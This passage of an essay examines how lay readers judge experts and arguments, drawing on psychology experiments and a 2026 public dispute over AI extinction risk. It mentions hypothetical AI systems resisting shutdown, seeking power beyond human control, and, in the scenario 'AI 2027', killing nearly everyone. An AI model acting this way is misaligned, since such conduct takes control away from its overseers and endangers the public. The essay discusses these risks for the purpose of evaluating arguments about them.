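Goldman says which kinds of evidence matter but gives little advice on what to look up. Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) gives more. She ranks sources by expertise, from people with no scientific training, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers on the question and the leaders among them. She then lists reasons to trust a source less. Some concern honesty, such as a conflict of interest, past fraud or quoting opponents out of context. Others concern what she calls epistemic responsibility, such as avoiding peer review, repeating a claim without answering those who have refuted it, or promoting crank theories on other subjects. Finally, the reader checks whether the sources that still seem credible agree with one another.

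Anderson claims that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily judge experts this way, and demonstrates it on global warming. That case is favourable because the experts largely agree, and the checklist gives a clear answer when a well-defined field has reached a consensus. Critics have concentrated on cases where the field is poorly defined or has not reached a consensus.

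One objection to judging experts by signs of expertise is that people can fake them. Neil Levy, in *Bad Beliefs* (2022), describes an environment polluted with imitations of expertise, such as journals that print anything for a fee. The American College of Pediatricians, a small conservative advocacy group, has a name that a parent could easily confuse with that of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body. A careful reader can discover the difference in a few minutes, but only if they suspect there is one. People also have more reason to fake the signs on a checklist as it becomes better known.

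Judging experts is harder still when people dispute which field a question belongs to. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), points out that in some subjects it takes expertise to recognise expertise, and there is no independent test, such as whether a bridge stands or a patient recovers. A novice who starts with poor judgement will choose poor advisers, who will then recommend others like themselves. Whether AI could destroy humanity is partly a question of this sort. Someone who builds neural networks knows how they work but may know little about how governments respond to a crisis. Experts at the top of Anderson's ranking also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe while LeCun is unworried.

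People also apply the criteria selectively. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), showed Americans the impressive CV of an invented scientist and varied only the scientist's position on a disputed risk, such as letting people carry concealed handguns. Participants were much more likely to call the scientist a trustworthy expert when the position suited their values. This needn't be pure prejudice, since someone with good evidence that a claim is false has some reason to think less of a person who asserts it. But a reader who judges experts this way can't also use credentials to check whether their own view is wrong, as a skeptic facing a new warning would need to do.

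### Humility as a cue

A source's willingness to admit error seems a promising addition to the list. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with about 2,000 participants. Participants trusted a scientist more and believed the research more when the scientist was described as intellectually humble, meaning aware that their beliefs might be wrong.

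Those results concern persuasion. Because the experimenters wrote the descriptions, the studies can't show whether humble scientists are right more often. There is reason to expect that they are, since someone who looks for mistakes should find more of them, but any author can easily write a sentence admitting uncertainty. Publicly changing one's mind is harder to fake, and so is saying in advance what evidence would prompt the change. Carlsmith admitted uncertainty in his report by calling his estimate unstable, and he publicly changed his mind a year later by doubling it. The revision shows that he was still thinking about the question, but not whether the new figure is better than the old one.

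### Following the money in 2026

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. To show how much they can matter, Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may arise because companies choose to sponsor analyses of their more promising drugs. Either way, praise for a drug is weaker evidence when the manufacturer paid for the analysis, and criticism is stronger evidence.

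In the autumn of 2026 this kind of reasoning dominated the public argument about AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI doing research that makes large models more capable. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warning could be both sincere and marketing. He argues that companies seeking enormous investment need to be selling something enormously powerful, and that a technology able to end civilisation sounds capable of answering email. He grants that the risks can be real, but says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not".

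Suppose Serazio is right and a company's chief executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed. Then the warning has no value as evidence, like the opinion of a second expert who follows the first regardless of the truth. A reader who gave the danger a 10 percent chance before hearing the warning should still give it 10 percent. Many people go further and treat a self-interested warning as a sign that the danger is invented, which would make sense only if executives were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

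Scott Alexander, the blogger who recommends ignoring clever arguments outside one's own field, disputes the claim that warnings about AI risk are advertising for AI companies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before either Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Amodei's concern therefore can't have begun as advertising for his company, although the business may affect how often he repeats it and in what terms.

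Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, along with Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom he counts as affiliated with a major AI company. That description is generous for Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, as Alexander says. But Hinton resigned to warn people, and others risked or gave up more money to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise it. Coxon probably gave up millions too. LeCun, the only one of the three prizewinners who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

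When employees give up a lot of money to resign in alarm, that is good evidence that they are sincere. It is weaker evidence of danger, because sincere people can be mistaken and the public hears more about those who leave than those who stay. If one employee in 200 would resign in alarm however safe the technology was, companies with 10,000 staff between them would produce 50 such resignations. To learn much from the number who quit, an outsider would need to know how many colleagues saw the same evidence and stayed, and why.

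The people who attack the warnings also have interests. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, sorted more than 10,000 Twitter posts into nine lines of attack, such as tying AI safety to the political left or calling effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". All nine surged after Coxon resigned. Johnston traces much of the activity to accounts with links to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House, but concedes that wealthy groups also fund the warnings. His analysis shows that people with a stake in avoiding regulation spread these attacks, but not that anyone paid them to. Opponents acting independently would also have posted more after a resignation that attracted 173 million views. He searched for accounts that promoted the backlash, so he can't say how typical they are of people who doubt the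 danger.

*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) traces many of those who warn about AI to a community devoted to rational thinking. It accuses that community of incubating salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science, and argues that this history matters now that its alumni want the public's trust. The history is partly relevant to an outsider, because dozens of worried researchers who took their views from the same few writers would count for less than dozens who reached those views separately. Under Anderson's checklist, a reader would also mark down sources who promote crank theories. But how people behaved in a Berkeley group house has no bearing on whether a powerful AI system would resist being switched off.

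### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker and Alexander disagreed about this distinction between arguers and arguments, and on 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Both are outsiders on Anderson's scale, since Pinker is a cognitive psychologist and Alexander is a psychiatrist. Each also has a published position to defend. Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) expressed scepticism about AI doom, and Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which one of two endings has an AI kill nearly everyone.

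In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate on 26 September. He argued that such events reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. Goldman's warning about smooth performers supports this argument. Pinker praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, apologised for any offence and said he had never called him names. He still considered most doom scenarios preposterous, but wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

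Alexander had accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker answered that he had mainly contributed arguments, and listed four. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can offer arguments and also pass on insults. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on 6 October, Alexander (2026) agrees that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but explains that he wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing dishonourable. He promises to answer the arguments first and then, separately, to impugn Pinker's honour.

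Pinker first argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can grow from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and it can know only what observation and experiment reveal. Alexander replies that his argument doesn't depend on such an exotic idea. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together in people, other animals and across generations of AI models, so a model that is better at translation is usually also better at forecasting.

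Alexander and Pinker are arguing about a premise here, and a novice can follow some of the argument. Alexander has the stronger case on whether it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another. The correlation between abilities doesn't settle Pinker's other point, because a very intelligent system might still have to wait for slow experiments before it could do anything dramatic. Whether it would have to wait is a crux of the disagreement, and neither man's character affects the answer.

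Some of Alexander's remarks about Pinker do help a reader who can't judge that crux. He says Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much smarter than it already was. In 2022, when GPT-3 failed at problems such as adding one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would also fail. GPT-4 got the sum right, and an internal OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. These remarks criticize Pinker himself, but they concern his track record, which is on Goldman's list. Remarks about someone's lifestyle don't fit the list unless the lifestyle makes errors more likely.

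In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, Pinker (2026) also uses his opponent's record, noting that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. He adds that 2027, the year the scenario's authors thought most likely, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later. But the passage he quotes from the scenario puts the killing in mid-2030. By the end of 2027, readers will know more about how well its authors predicted AI's abilities, but very little about whether an AI will turn on people.

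Pinker's record has the same limit. His predictions about arithmetic bear on the early premises in an argument like Carlsmith's, which concern what AI will be able to do. They are much less relevant to the later ones, such as whether people could stop a system that sought power. Robbins's parody, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), suggests that most readers never reached the premises. Robbins writes that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they disagree about.

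### When nobody has a track record

When experts have no track record on the question itself, readers can still use credentials to rule out people who don't know the subject, but not to choose between Hinton and LeCun. A speaker's motives can be a reason to ignore a statement, or occasionally to take it more seriously because the speaker gave something up to make it. Motives are hard to judge in the AI dispute because the two sides disagree about whether frightening the public is good for business. Agreement among experts is useful once the reader has checked who learned what from whom, which takes more than ten minutes.

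How experts handle objections is a better guide, especially in writing, where speed and charm matter less. A reader can see whether an author states the opposing argument in a form its supporters would accept, answers it, and stops repeating points that others have refuted. Readers can also check the parts of the case that require no expertise, such as whether a quotation is accurate, whether a cited survey found what the author says, and whether the author's short-range predictions came true. An author can fake these signs only by doing much of the work that a careful author would do. Experiments in which people choose between advisers of known accuracy show how well people use such signs.

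These checks test whether an author is careful. Careful authors can still be wrong about the future, so the checks deserve only modest weight, but that can be enough to make an argument worth reading in full. In the office that received a thousand warnings, an argument whose author lacked credentials had about a 0.5 percent chance of being sound. If sound arguments are three times as likely as unsound ones to pass these checks, passing raises that chance to about 1.5 percent, slightly above the 1.25 percent at which a full reading became worthwhile.

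## Experiments on length, jargon and polish

A hurried reader may take a report's length, technical language or neat presentation as a sign of quality. Psychologists measure the effect of these cues by giving people the same content in versions that differ in one feature, such as the vocabulary or the sound of a recording. If the versions get different ratings, the feature caused the difference. Most of these experiments use a paragraph or a short recording, so they are better evidence about first impressions than about how people judge a long document as they read on.

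### Nine arguments or three

Petty and Cacioppo, who proposed the two routes to persuasion, ran the best-known experiment on how the number of arguments affects readers (*The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, 1984). Students read three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for making undergraduates pass a comprehensive exam. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. A weak one was that examining only graduate students was like racial discrimination. Petty and Cacioppo also led some students to expect that the exam would affect them, and others that it wouldn't.

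Students with nothing at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after reading three, even when the arguments were weak. They could see that there were many arguments without examining any of them. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, point out that weak arguments often look weak only on careful reading, so people who go by the number of arguments tend not to notice whether they are weak or strong. Students who expected to face the exam did read carefully. Strong arguments persuaded them, but extra weak ones only gave them more to object to.

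According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), many researchers have reused Petty and Cacioppo's materials and confirmed that involved readers respond to the strength of arguments. The evidence that uninvolved readers respond to the number of arguments is less consistent. In an earlier experiment by Chaiken, six arguments persuaded involved readers more than two did, but the number made no difference to uninvolved readers, who went by whether the speaker was likable. Perhaps people who aren't thinking hard use whichever cue is easiest to notice, and in Chaiken's experiment that was the speaker.

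### When a weak reason is worse than none

An extra argument can make a long report less persuasive, though writers often include every argument they have because they assume one more can't hurt. When experimenters added weak arguments to strong ones in another message about comprehensive exams, involved readers found the whole message less persuasive. Earlier tests of this had given conflicting results.

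Even a single weak reason for a claim can make people believe it less. In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) asked people how likely various policy goals were, such as a large increase in the share of American cars that are hybrid or electric. Some of them first read about a modest measure that would help, such as a small tax credit. This group thought success less likely than did people who had read no reason, although participants who rated the measures separately agreed that they would help. In another experiment, weak evidence for an outcome in the 2010 congressional elections made people less willing to bet on it.

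A reader can rationally lower an estimate after seeing a weak argument if it suggests that the author has nothing better. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true. If the claim is true, a well-informed author will have a strong argument 80 percent of the time and only a weak one otherwise. If it is false, the author will have a strong argument 10 percent of the time. A reader who sees only a weak argument should then lower the estimate to about 9 percent. Fernbach and colleagues designed one of their experiments to exclude this explanation, and the effect remained. They think people concentrate on the cause in front of them and forget the others.

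That would be a problem for anyone who illustrates a risk with one detailed scenario. A reader who finds the scenario far-fetched may judge the disaster less likely than they would have without any scenario, because they stop considering the other ways it could happen.

### Padding

Longer texts usually give more reasons. A longer report may answer more objections, and a longer reply from an AI system may contain more facts. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated length from content by padding short explanations with words that added no information. More than 300 people rated explanations of psychological findings from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). Long versions averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12.

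The difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much ratings vary. It is less than a third of the 0.71 points that separated good explanations from bad ones, so quality affected these readers' ratings more than length did. The effect may not be general, because women rated the long versions 0.41 points higher while men rated them very slightly lower. The researchers had no explanation for this.

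### Irrelevant brain science

The same experiment followed up a famous result about jargon. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) gave readers good and bad explanations for 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was circular, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Half the readers saw versions that also said brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe, a remark that explains nothing.

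The 81 readers with no training in neuroscience gave these average ratings, again from −3 to +3:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

Adding an irrelevant remark about neuroscience barely changed readers' ratings of good explanations but greatly raised their ratings of circular ones. The gap between the two shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, so the remark made readers worse at telling good explanations from bad. The circular explanations also misled twenty-two students taking a neuroscience class. They didn't mislead forty-eight experts, who rated good explanations lower when these included irrelevant neuroscience.

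This experiment uses circular explanations, which are bad whether or not readers like them. It therefore avoids the problem O'Keefe found in persuasion research, where "strong" arguments are simply the ones readers like.

Later experiments confirm that adding neuroscience to an explanation raises its ratings, but not that it helps bad explanations more than good ones. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested 385 students in four experiments and found that neuroscience raised the ratings of good and circular explanations alike. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, registered their plan in advance and collected ratings from 430 people. Neuroscience raised ratings among those with less expertise, and again there was no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more. If it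 raises the ratings of both equally, it makes readers more lenient but no worse at telling good explanations from bad ones.

Väth and colleagues were more struck by how little the quality of an explanation affected its rating. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on the seven-point scale, and some experts with years in academia gave circular ones a 2 or a 3. Ratings also depend heavily on the choice of example. In a classroom exercise that used a single item, 887 students gave their highest rating to the good explanation without neuroscience, and adding neuroscience lowered its rating from 0.83 to 0.28.

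Across 60 experiments with laypeople, adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it, but 0.09 when they said whether they were convinced. So technical language mostly gives readers a feeling of understanding. That feeling might lead them to choose a report to read, even if it convinces few of them.

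Pictures of brain scans do less than neuroscience text to make a claim believable. People often cite two early studies as evidence that the pictures make claims more believable, but Farah and Hook (2013) point out in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* that one of them, the 2008 experiment by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, didn't test pictures. They also reviewed more recent research and found little support for the idea. In the experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, adding a scan to neuroscience text made no difference. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that simple references to the brain had the same effect as specialist terms.

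Technical language may do little to win over skeptics. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about an invented brain study. Readers called the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study when it didn't. The neuroscience did not override prior belief, but everyone read a version that included it, so the experiment didn't test how much it added.

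### A meaningless equation

Mathematics can impress readers in the same way. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to judge two research abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about job seekers with criminal records. One abstract, chosen at random, included an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The sentence made no sense in either abstract, but adding it raised the rating by 4.7 points out of 100, or about 0.22 standard deviations.

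The effect depended on what people had studied. Those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher, and those in other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. Those in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference too small to mean much. The effect was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100, so an aide who reads policy papers all day may be as easy to impress with an equation as a newcomer. This is a single experiment with two abstracts and one equation, but its result fits the finding that neuroscientists are not swayed by irrelevant neuroscience.

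### Long words and bad microphones

Difficult language can also count against an author. In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86 percent admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2005) ran five experiments, with 273 students in all, to test whether this works. In the first, he took extracts from graduate school applications and replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The average rating fell from 0.67 to −2.1 on a scale from −7 (certain to reject) to +7 (certain to accept).

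Replacing words using a thesaurus can also introduce the wrong word, so the altered essays may simply have been worse. Oppenheimer therefore replaced long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original. A hard-to-read font lowered another author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04.

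Oppenheimer's explanation is fluency, or how easily people can process something. People treat fluency as information about a text or its author. Other experiments have found that it makes statements seem truer and increases confidence. If Oppenheimer is right, readers should stop blaming the author when they can see that something else made the text hard to read. He tested this by printing an essay on a machine that was low on toner, and readers rated its author a point more intelligent than when the print was clear. He thinks they overcorrected for the bad print.

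The evidence from these experiments is weaker than their fame suggests. Oppenheimer reports that the result of the first experiment had less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, but his statistics imply about 9 percent. The font experiment meets the 5 percent threshold only with a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. The toner experiment had only 27 participants. The results are consistent with one another, but none is strong enough to rely on by itself.

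Needless long words hurt an author while needless neuroscience helps, perhaps because neuroscience seems to add a fact from a respected field, whereas a longer synonym only makes the text harder to read. Oppenheimer also tested Stanford students, who could understand the difficult version and see that its point was simple.

Sound quality has similar effects, and the evidence for them is better. Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*, played people the same conference talks and radio interviews with scientists in good or poor audio. Poor audio made the researcher and the research seem worse. Bild and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments on courtroom witnesses, with 593 participants. Bad sound reduced a witness's credibility by 0.32 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.55 in another, and listeners gave the evidence less weight when they judged guilt. They also remembered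 fewer of the key facts, so part of the effect may come from taking in less of the testimony. Brian Scholl and colleagues had hundreds of people each listen to one recording of someone making an insurance claim or interviewing for a job (reported by Michigan Public, 2025). Tinny recordings made the speakers seem less intelligent and less convincing.

Easy reading can also affect how much readers trust their own judgement. Scharrer and colleagues (2017), in *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, gave laypeople real science articles written either for the public or for experts. After the popular articles, readers agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgement of them. Ease may not be the whole cause, because popular writers also leave out qualifications and methods. But a clear two-page summary of a technical argument could leave a busy aide feeling able to judge a question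 that still needs a specialist.

### Text that may come from a machine

Readers of long documents now also wonder whether an AI wrote them. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The AI label therefore made readers more skeptical without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

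Longer messages seem to suffer less from being labeled as AI-written. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as geoengineering. Some readers were told that the author was an AI, some that it was a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten readers believed the labels. Readers can judge a message by the reasons it contains, while a headline gives them little to judge apart from its source.

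Real documents rarely carry such labels, so readers have to guess. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, found that people did little better than chance at spotting AI-written personal profiles, partly because they took features such as first-person pronouns as evidence of a human author. Practice helps, as Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found when they recruited five people who often used AI for writing. The group's majority verdict was wrong about only one of 300 articles. Text from newer models may be harder to detect. Even identifying the author correctly doesn't show whether the argument is sound, since people can use AI to write up good research as well as bad.

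### What changing one cue can't show

In most of these experiments, the experimenters randomly chose which readers got the padding, the equation or the bad recording. Random assignment lets them conclude that the cue changed people's ratings, but it also removes any link the cue normally has with quality. Suppose that 60 of every 100 long reports are sound, but only 30 of every 100 short ones. A reader who accepts the long reports and rejects the short ones judges 130 out of 200 correctly. If an experimenter takes the same 200 reports, pads a random half and trims the rest, each half contains about 45 sound reports, and the same reader judges only about 100 correctly. The experiment would show a bias in a reader whose habit works quite well outside the laboratory.

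Oppenheimer cites research in which students who used more long words in their assignments also had higher exam grades. The readers in his experiments may therefore have marked authors down for something that often goes with ability. But an author can also take long words from a thesaurus without having the knowledge that usually comes with them.

Poor audio is more likely to mislead people in ordinary life. Newman and Schwarz point out that the quality of a recording depends on technical staff, so it should reveal little about the research. But their argument rests on how recordings are made, not on the experiment's ratings, which would have been the same even if good researchers always had good microphones.

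A cue can also become a less reliable sign of quality over time. A long report with tidy references was at least a sign of effort when it took weeks to write, but an author can now produce one with AI in minutes. Readers who learned to respect length and polish from older documents may therefore overvalue them now, but only a comparison of real documents, both sound and unsound, could show by how much.

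## Quick judgements checked against known answers

Over the past fifteen years, psychologists and economists have repeated hundreds of published experiments with new participants, and about half of the original results did not appear again. These repeats provide evidence about which published findings hold up. An investigator can therefore show someone a finding, ask whether repeating the experiment will give the same result, and check the answer against what happened. Other researchers have run similar tests with news stories, websites and advisers.

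### Guessing which findings will hold up

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to judge whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Other laboratories had already repeated all 27 experiments, and 14 of the findings had replicated. About half the participants read only a short description of each finding, and they were right 59 percent of the time. The rest also saw a rating of the strength of the original evidence, such as "moderate evidence", and were right 67 percent of the time.

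Random guessing would score 50 percent, and answering yes every time would score 52. With the descriptions alone, the judges got about two more answers right out of 27 than they would have by always answering yes, and adding the verdicts on the evidence raised their score by about another two. The judges were too optimistic about the findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, but they could still tell the two groups apart better than chance.

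The judges did best on the findings they felt surest about. *Want to know whether a psychology study will replicate?* (Singal, 2019) gives two examples. The judges were confident that people avoid a charity when they learn that much of their gift will be spent on administration, and that finding did replicate. They were least confident in a claim that looking at a picture of Rodin's statue *The Thinker* lowers belief in God by 20 points out of 100. It failed to replicate, and its lead author later called the study "outright silly".

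This gives skeptics some support for dismissing a claim because it sounds absurd. But the judges had spent their lives among people who give to charity and hold religious beliefs, so their sense of what was plausible drew on a good deal of evidence. Nobody has comparable experience of a new virus or of a machine more capable than people.

The judges also had descriptions that experts had written for them. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) removed that help in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*. They gave 405 people who do small online tasks for pay abstracts from 89 psychology papers, each with the method section for one experiment. Participants made an effort. They typically spent 29 minutes on two papers, and in 92 percent of responses they correctly reported the experiment's sample size. In two-thirds of responses, they said they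 had at least a general idea of what the experiment had found.

Even so, their forecasts did not predict replication. The average forecast for each of the 89 papers was above 50 percent, but only 36 had replicated, so the group's verdict was right 40 percent of the time. Correcting for this optimism doesn't help, because papers with higher forecasts were no more likely to replicate than papers with lower ones. The earlier experiment isn't directly comparable, since Wang and colleagues used different findings and left out the results sections. Still, of these tests, theirs is the closest to the situation of the aide with a technical report, and it suggests that readers can follow a text reasonably well without being able to tell whether to believe it.

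Specialists have usually done better. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2025) reviews four projects in which researchers bet on whether 103 findings would replicate. The betting prices predicted the correct result 73 percent of the time. But when specialists forecast the results of 22 tests of whether established theories would hold in a new setting, they were right 50 percent of the time. Judging a new risk is more like that task than like betting on replications.

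Marcoci and colleagues then ran their own test, using preprints (papers posted before peer review) about the social side of the pandemic. They recruited 88 beginners and 98 people experienced in evaluating research. Participants made private estimates, discussed them in groups and revised them. Replication teams had good evidence on 29 of the preprints' claims and found that 19 held up.

| Judges | Material | Correct | Score for giving the same answer every time |
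|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Short descriptions of 27 findings | 59% | 52% (yes) |
| Laypeople | The same, plus the strength of the evidence | 67% | 52% (yes) |
| Laypeople | Abstracts and methods from 89 papers | 40% | 60% (no) |
| Beginners, after discussion | 29 claims from COVID-19 preprints | 69% | 66% (yes) |
| Experienced judges, after discussion | The same 29 claims | 61% | 66% (yes) |

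The last column is a demanding standard because judges don't know in advance which blanket answer will score best. But a score of 69 percent can mean little when two-thirds of the claims are true, since calling every claim true would score almost as well. With only 29 claims, the gap between beginners and experienced judges is too small to matter.

Larger efforts have had somewhat better results. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compared a betting market with structured group discussion on 37 replications. The market classified 73 percent correctly and the discussion 68 percent. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, either method would rank the one that replicated higher about three times in four.

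Software can now do some of this screening too. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes the last round of a public competition, in which researchers scored automated forecasts from 15 teams on 41 health claims. Of the claims the programs rated in the top fifth, 61 percent replicated, compared with 29 percent in the bottom fifth. But seven of the teams did no better overall than they would have by giving every claim a 50 percent chance, partly because their programs were overconfident. An office could use such a program to choose what to read first, but the program isn't accurate enough to determine whether a claim is true.

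The "known answers" in these tests depend partly on how a successful replication is defined. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) applied thirteen criteria for success to their results, and the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent. Some of the judges' mistakes would count as correct answers under a different criterion.

### Headlines in seven seconds

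People do much better with news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 research papers in which about 194,000 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news stories, usually from a headline, sometimes with a picture. In nearly all the papers, fact-checking organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact had identified the false stories. Participants rated true stories as more accurate than false ones by 1.12 standard deviations, about four times the effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation.

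Pfänder and Altay also compared how far people's ratings of true stories fell short of full belief with how far their ratings of false stories fell short of full disbelief. On average, people doubted true stories more than they believed false ones, and this excess doubt was 0.32 standard deviations. Among the 42,000 people whose individual answers were available, 80 percent rated true stories higher than false ones, and 59 percent showed excess doubt.

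Politics had no clear effect on how well people separated true stories from false ones, but people rated stories that didn't suit their side as less accurate, whether the stories were true or false. In signal detection terms, they set a higher threshold for believing those stories. An aide who did the same with risk reports would still rank the reports from each political camp sensibly, but would dismiss too many sound ones from the opposing camp.

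These results may not apply to warnings. Fact-checkers choose stories that already look suspicious and have begun to spread, so the false items may be unusually easy to spot. In three of the articles, participants instead judged headlines from news outlets as soon as they appeared. These participants were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much. A new risk argument is more like those fresh headlines, because nobody has yet singled it out as doubtful.

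Giving people more time improves their judgement of headlines. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked about 600 Americans to judge political headlines twice. For the first answer, participants had seven seconds, roughly the time it takes to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read. For the second, they could take as long as they liked. When they reconsidered, they believed fewer of the false headlines but about as many of the true ones. The improvement was the same whether or not a headline suited their politics, so the extra thought didn't make them more partisan.

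The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* reports that, in a review of 31 American studies, more analytical people distinguished true from false news better than others but also favoured their own side more. An analytical aide may therefore screen arguments better on average but worse on the topics the office cares about most.

A few seconds of extra thought can help people judge a headline because they can use what they already know about politicians, prices and crime. More time with a page about virology may not help a reader who knows nothing about the subject.

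### Leaving the page

Such a reader can check other sources. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One task concerned the American College of Pediatricians, the advocacy group that Levy's readers might mistake for the American Academy of Pediatrics. Participants saw an article about bullying on each group's site and had up to five minutes per site to judge the site's trustworthiness. They could click on anything and search the web as usual.

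Wineburg and McGrew gave two points for a correct and specific description of the organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one.

| | Score for the College (out of 2) | Score for the Academy (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and most students preferred the College, a worse result than random guessing would be expected to produce.

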